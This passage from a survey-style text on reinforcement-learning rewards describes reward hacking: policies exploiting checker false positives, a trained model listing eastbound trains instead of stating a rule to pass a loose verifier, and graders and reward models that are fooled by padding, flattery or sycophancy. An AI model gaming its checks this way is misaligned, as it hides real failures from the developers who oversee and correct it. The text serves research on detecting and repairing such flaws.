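Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what else the policy did when it used each word. The first word fitted easily into ordinary reasoning, so the policy added it and kept solving the sums. Eventually every output earned the reward, and learning stopped because rewards no longer differed within a group. When the policy used the second word, it tended to write computer code that it couldn't run and then make up a result. Rewarding the word strengthened that habit at the expense of step-by-step arithmetic.

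They measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the word would have had under a perfect checker. In the group of four answers with true rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 and advantages +1, −1, −1, +1, a word that occurs only in the two correct answers has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that occurs only in the wrong answers has −1. Common phrases with a negative value tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive value to stop progress early. Rare phrases with a negative value usually disappeared.

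The value of rewarding a keyword depends on the model as well as the word. Shao and colleagues rewarded a keyword linked to writing code, and their Qwen mathematics model improved because its code was usually better than its reasoning in words.

Egashira and colleagues also showed that a checker that makes fewer errors can harm training more. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and training stopped improving early. When they halved the range so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side, the initial false-positive rate fell and J therefore rose, but the results got worse, especially for the OLMo model. This was probably because the narrower range rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

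Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across the 58 studies in their review. A false positive in a fixed rule does little harm if the policy doesn't learn to trigger it. In one study, incomplete tests for computer programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

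### Fixed rules that reward a shortcut

How hard a fixed rule is to exploit depends on what it checks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked them to find a rule that explained the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east".

A simple program can check whether the proposed rule labels every train correctly. But an output that just lists the eastbound trains also passes, even though it explains nothing and would be useless for a new train. Helff and colleagues wrote a stricter check that renames the trains and applies the output again, so that a list of names fails while a real rule still works.

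Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model were trained for about 500 steps, differing only in which check supplied the reward. When the looser check supplied it, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The looser score then kept rising while the stricter one stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the stricter check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

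Released models also use this shortcut. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, and the larger GPT-5 on one. Helff and colleagues found no cases in models they believed had not been trained with answer checkers, though they had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. A comparison of two OLMo models is more informative because their training is public. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 never used the shortcut in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, used it 13 times.

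More reasoning did not prevent the shortcut either. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning setting but took it 32 times at the middle setting, where it also solved more tasks properly.

This experiment partly supports both sides of the argument about fixed rules. A policy exploited a program that contained no neural network, but once the researchers understood the loophole, they could close it with another program. Nobody can repair a learned reward model that directly. However, the stricter check covers only the loophole that Helff and colleagues noticed, and a gap near zero can't rule out shortcuts that pass both checks. A loophole may also explain why accuracy fell in Su and colleagues' study, but they did not test for this.

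### Rubrics under training

A reward based on written rules can fail because the grader misapplies a rule or because the rules leave out something important. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review separated these problems by training on medical rubrics with a weak grader and a strong one. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the outputs did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with the strong grader. Even so, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the outputs from before training on 78.4% of prompts, so the better grader had not made up for what the rubrics left out.

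The time a policy takes to find a grader's weakness also varies. In another study, researchers gave graders eight known biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find.

Splitting a judgment into separate checks may still make a reward harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based grader that produced better policies in training than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate than they were on RewardBench, a standard test with fixed pairs of outputs.

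### Catching the problem during training

A developer who watches only the training reward will mistake reward hacking for progress. Huang and colleagues noticed the hacking because they regularly had GPT-4o judge fresh answers to 1,000 training questions. This check requires a second judge that the policy has not been trained to satisfy, and it detects reward hacking only after the hacking has begun.

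Using a better judge for part of the training can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect checker on every tenth step, and runs that had stopped improving early now came close to full accuracy. For the word that had caused collapse, they needed the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

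*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to correct each update. The method reduced reward hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, a simplified setting in which each decision is independent of the others. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against learnable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

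## What can be checked under each kind of reward

A developer who notices reward hacking during training still has to find the fault in the reward, which is much easier with some rewards than others. The term "verifiable", which supporters of answer checkers use for their rewards, combines two properties: coverage, or the range of outputs a reward can score, and *inspectability*, or how far a person can see why an output got its score. Any programmer can follow the steps of an answer checker for school mathematics, though it covers very little. A learned reward model can score almost any text, but by steps that nobody can follow.

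Learned reward models can score qualities that nobody had managed to write rules for. They can detect when a summary reverses who did what to whom, which ROUGE-1 cannot, and they can score a reply's tone or helpfulness without a reference answer. Their scores are far from perfect, but they measure these qualities better than a word count would.

Learned reward models are harder to inspect than rules. A researcher can read Loughran and McDonald's finance list and object to any word on it. Reading the billions of parameters in Skywork's reward model would not show whether Jane's omission from the wrong answer about the apples affected that answer's score.

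### One disputed score

Suppose a policy must give the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The reference answer is "1/2", and the policy's output ends with "1/2.", including the full stop. The answer is correct but gets a low score, and the developer wants to know why.

Under a fixed rule, the developer can trace the score to a line of code. For example, Xin found that Math-Verify rejected a correctly typeset 1/2 when a full stop followed it. Running the checker again without the full stop changes the score from 0 to 1, and stepping through the code shows where the two runs diverge. The developer can then strip final punctuation before the comparison and rerun the checker on old outputs to see which other scores change. With a word-list score, the software can print the words it counted.

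Under written rules, the developer can see which proposition failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader applies three propositions from Mu and colleagues and gives the output a probability of 0.20 for being complete and accurate, 0.02 for judgmental language and 0.03 for not following from the conversation. The last two probabilities are low, as they should be, so the problem is with "complete and accurate". The developer can't tell from these numbers whether the grader misread the full stop, got the probability wrong, or expected an explanation because the rule asks for completeness as well as accuracy.

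A learned reward model returns one number for an output, such as −1.3. To test whether the final full stop affected the score, the developer can delete it and score the output again. If the score rises to 2.1, the full stop mattered in this output, but it might not matter at the end of a longer answer. There is also no line of code to correct. Most methods for checking learned reward models are larger, more careful versions of this experiment.

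### An audit of mathematics checkers

Xin audited four checker configurations whose code anyone could read, but none accepted every rewritten answer that meant exactly the same as the original. Xin's program rewrote reference answers in 43 ways and collected 307,420 verdicts. A checker is wrong if it rejects a rewriting that keeps the meaning, such as an added line break, or accepts one that changes it, such as adding 1 to the answer. Errors can therefore be identified without a person or larger model judging each verdict.

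| Checker | Equivalent rewritings accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison after tidying | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| String, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The simplest checker, string comparison, ranks first partly because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. String comparison is not meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions such as 2/4, and it rejected all 2,696 of them. Counting those would lower its score to about 87%, level with the second checker. Xin also had to invent 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers, because sets and intervals are rare in the usual datasets. On the real answers alone, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

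A programmer could find the causes of these errors. The second checker failed on correct answers only by crashing while reading them, with about half of the crashes on unreduced fractions, so the fix belongs in the code that reads answers, not in the comparison. The checker also accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The resulting 16% average error rate comes entirely from one setting, which allows a difference of one part in 10,000.

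Aggarwal and colleagues could also name a cause for each of their examples. In one, rule-based software failed to match two forms of the same probability density. The reference had 1 + v² where the output had v² + 1, and the exponent was also written differently.

Readable code therefore did not prevent the errors, and finding them took systematic testing. But once a test had exposed an error, a reader could see in the code where to repair it. Xin trained no models, so the audit doesn't show how much these errors matter in training.

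Readers of a published result often can't use this advantage because they don't know which program produced the scores. Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. When the answer was in a box, one setting accepted 75.1% and the other 8.0%. Xin notes that papers almost never report the setting. According to Gupta and Joshi, the answer-extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

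The reference answers and tests that a fixed rule depends on also need checking. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, and in the annotations of 62% of sampled database-query tasks. Another audit sampled tasks involving real software bugs, and for 28.5% of them an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. One automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for only $3.60. But when language models wrote the new tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct patch.

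### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematical proof allows a much stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is proved, but the kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its writer intended.

A careless translation into Lean can turn a true statement into one that nobody can prove, or a false statement into one that is easy to prove. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The school rule that (a − b) + b = a then fails, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3 rather than 2. The claim that a − b is never negative, which is false for integers, becomes trivially true.

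*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The audit programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which had a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or empty. One version of one collection, ProverBench, accounted for 208 of the 398. The counts are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and some warnings are false alarms.

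Some of the faults were omissions. One statement left out the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs. Another included an inequality but left out the part of the problem about when the two sides are equal.

Other problems were wrong before anyone translated them. One gave the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation and gives u = 2, but x + u√3 is then 1 + 2√3, or about 4.46, which is not a power of 2 + √3. Swapping x and u in the formula gives 2 + √3, the first power, as it should.

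Such faults can raise or lower a model's measured ability. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Where a translation had made problems too easy, correcting it lowered the models' scores. The AI system Aristotle once solved a mistranslated version of a Paul Erdős problem that was weaker than the mathematician had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

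The software around the kernel can fail as well. Until version 4.20.0, a bug let one Lean command report success for a proof that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

Proof checking can still be a good reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into Lean automatically and rewarded those it could prove. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly 15 of every 100 accepted answers were wrong. In training, it did almost as well as rewards based on known correct answers, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 over nine tests for one model. People still have to check the translations. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mistranslations in 92 problems, it found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

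### Comparison tests for learned reward models

Developers who can't read a reward model can at least test it on comparisons it has not seen. The most widely used such test is RewardBench, which uses pairs of outputs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 requests. Most of them have one acceptable output and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the requests are previously unreleased messages from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original test.

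The best model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 at distinguishing answers that addressed the request from answers that strayed, and 96.7 on safety. It scored only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter *u*. Malik and colleagues built this part of the test with short programs, which can check such an instruction without error, so a fixed rule does better than a reward model on some of the tasks that the reward model covers.

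One part of the test uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and has no equivalent in ordinary answer checkers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the differences among the right answers. If the right answers' scores differed too much, training would push a policy towards always naming the same color.

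Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it works in best-of-*n* sampling. They used each of 113 reward models to pick one of 16 outputs per request, on requests from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

The scores were much less useful for predicting training results. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. A very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is weak evidence that training will go well and doesn't rule out reward hacking.

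### Edits that expose a preference

A benchmark score measures how often a reward model is wrong, but a developer also needs to know what causes the errors. Researchers look for causes by changing one feature of an output and comparing the reward model's scores for the two versions.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. To test length, they had a language model pad an answer, then rewrite the padded version to remove the padding. The same model had rewritten both versions, so its style could not explain a difference in score. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

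The four reward models preferred the padded answer 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on more than half the pairs. On lists they disagreed on only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models were close to that. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Testing a reward model on edited answers can therefore show either that it has a suspected bias or that it doesn't.

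Reward models seem to favor flattery more when the user is wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on factual and mathematical questions, keeping only questions where the model gave the correct answer the highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the reward models favored agreement with the user in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. This is compatible with the result from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who mostly varied the manner of a reply, whereas in this test agreeing with the user was factually wrong.

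Fein and colleagues also found that correcting one bias can create its opposite. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised length instead and sometimes ranked a wrong answer of ordinary length above a correct long one. All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

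*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length is most likely to affect flattery and expressed confidence too. A developer who tests only for length would miss those effects.

Bias tests can also help trace a reward model's preferences to its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind their four reward models. When only one answer was in list form, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature was marked as worse. This lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

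Each of these tests covers a bias that somebody already suspected. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead tested every possible one-token answer, because testing every answer is feasible only at that length. They had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

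One model's highest-scoring answers included "love", "felicity" and "wonder". The rankings differed greatly between reward models, even those from the same developer. The study also found unduly low scores for ordinary references to groups of people, such as "Jews" and "Black people", possibly a side effect of training against harmful text. Few developers would have thought to test for this. Extending the search to two-token answers would require scoring about 65 billion of them.

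### Looking inside a reward model

Some researchers look for a bias in a reward model's hidden representations. Fein and colleagues averaged the representations of long correct answers, did the same for short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction *p*. They could then remove whatever part of a representation *h* lay along that direction:

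h_new = h − ⟨p, h⟩ p

A simplified representation might have two numbers, one for length and one for correctness. If long correct answers average (3, 1) and short ones average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and *p* is (1, 0). A long correct answer at (3, 1) then becomes (3, 1) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1), so only its correctness counts towards the score.

The correction reduced the effect of length and lowered accuracy only slightly, with the five models' average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1 to 69.3. It did not work for siding with the user. Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong appear to share a direction, so the correction could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing useful agreement or causing other problems.

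Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a sum of labelled parts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a hidden representation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person would recognise. The score is then

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

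where each *z* is the strength of a feature in the output and each *w* is its weight. In their largest model, *M* is about 65,000, and at most 192 features can be active at once.

The weights look sensible. A feature labelled "Calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and one labelled "Harmful actions and advice" has −0.00088. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, scores for safe answers to safety-related requests rose and other scores hardly changed. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model with more parameters, so a readable sum need not be less accurate. The best ordinary model scored much higher, at 84.1.

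The labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that had activated each feature. One of the passages that activated the feature labeled "Ethical considerations" is a stock offer to answer any other questions, and one for "Derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about tourists in a bar. A developer who relied on the labels might believe that the model was rewarding ethics when it was partly rewarding a polite closing line.

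Other projects use the same tool on different material. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety features in an existing reward model and tests them by adding or removing bad comparisons in the training data. *IR³* (2026) produces a scorecard of features for each response, but it uses a reconstruction of the reward that may differ from the original. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) is more cautious about interpreting features. One feature that seemed to represent evaluative language also responded to common function words, and the researchers do not claim that their features cause a model's reasoning.

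### What stays hidden under written rules

Written rules give outsiders more to read than a learned reward model does. For Mu and colleagues' method, OpenAI released the propositions, the grader's instructions and the code. Comparing the grader's answers with the hand-labelled outputs also shows how often it was right about each proposition.

This makes a disputed score much easier to argue about, because a person can identify the number they disagree with and calculate how much changing it affects the total. In the earlier invented example, the judgmental refusal scored 1.60 after a penalty of 1.80, because the grader gave it a 0.90 probability of being judgmental and the weight was −2. If a person finds nothing judgmental in the refusal and thinks the probability should have been 0.05, that change would reduce the penalty to 0.10 and raise the total to 3.30, above the polite refusal's 2.80.

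The grader is a neural network, like any learned reward model, so the reason for the 0.90 is still hidden inside it. Someone who reads the rules can't foresee some of its errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave language-model judges answers consisting only of a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. In another study, 18 judges applied rubric items that had caused disagreement. Their accuracy on the harder half ranged from about 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

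Using several graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes. Retraining a grader on the tricks that fooled it helps it resist those tricks. In one experiment, retraining cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained graders 8.75% to 31% of the time.

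The fitted weights are also harder to interpret than their small number suggests, because a proposition can affect the total both directly and through the five class probabilities, which multiply several propositions together. For example, an apology can raise the total even if the weight for apologising is 0. If the weight for the ideal class is +2 and the probability of an apology rises from 0.5 to 1, the product for the ideal class doubles, and the total normally rises too. The total also includes the score from a learned reward model, which comes with no explanation. If that score put one output ahead of another, a reader can't explain the ranking from the propositions.

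The table sets out what people can read, test and correct under each kind of reward.

| Reward | What it can score | What people can read | What they can test | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list or overlap score | Any text, often poorly | The list or formula and every match | Agreement with human ratings | The list, formula or reference text |
| Answer checker | Outputs with a reference answer or tests | The code, reference answers and tests | Equivalent rewritings and altered answers | The faulty line, reference or test |
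| Proof checker | Proofs of formal statements | The statement and the proof | Counterexamples and contradictory conditions; a reader must judge the meaning | The statement |
| Written rules with a grader | Anything the rules can describe | The rules, instructions, weights and each verdict | Verdicts against human labels; outputs designed to fool the grader | A rule or weight directly; the grader only by new instructions, retraining or replacement |
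| Learned reward model | Almost any text, with accuracy that varies by domain | The score, and sometimes features with approximate labels | Unseen comparisons and controlled edits | Training data, followed by retraining; a few simple biases directly |
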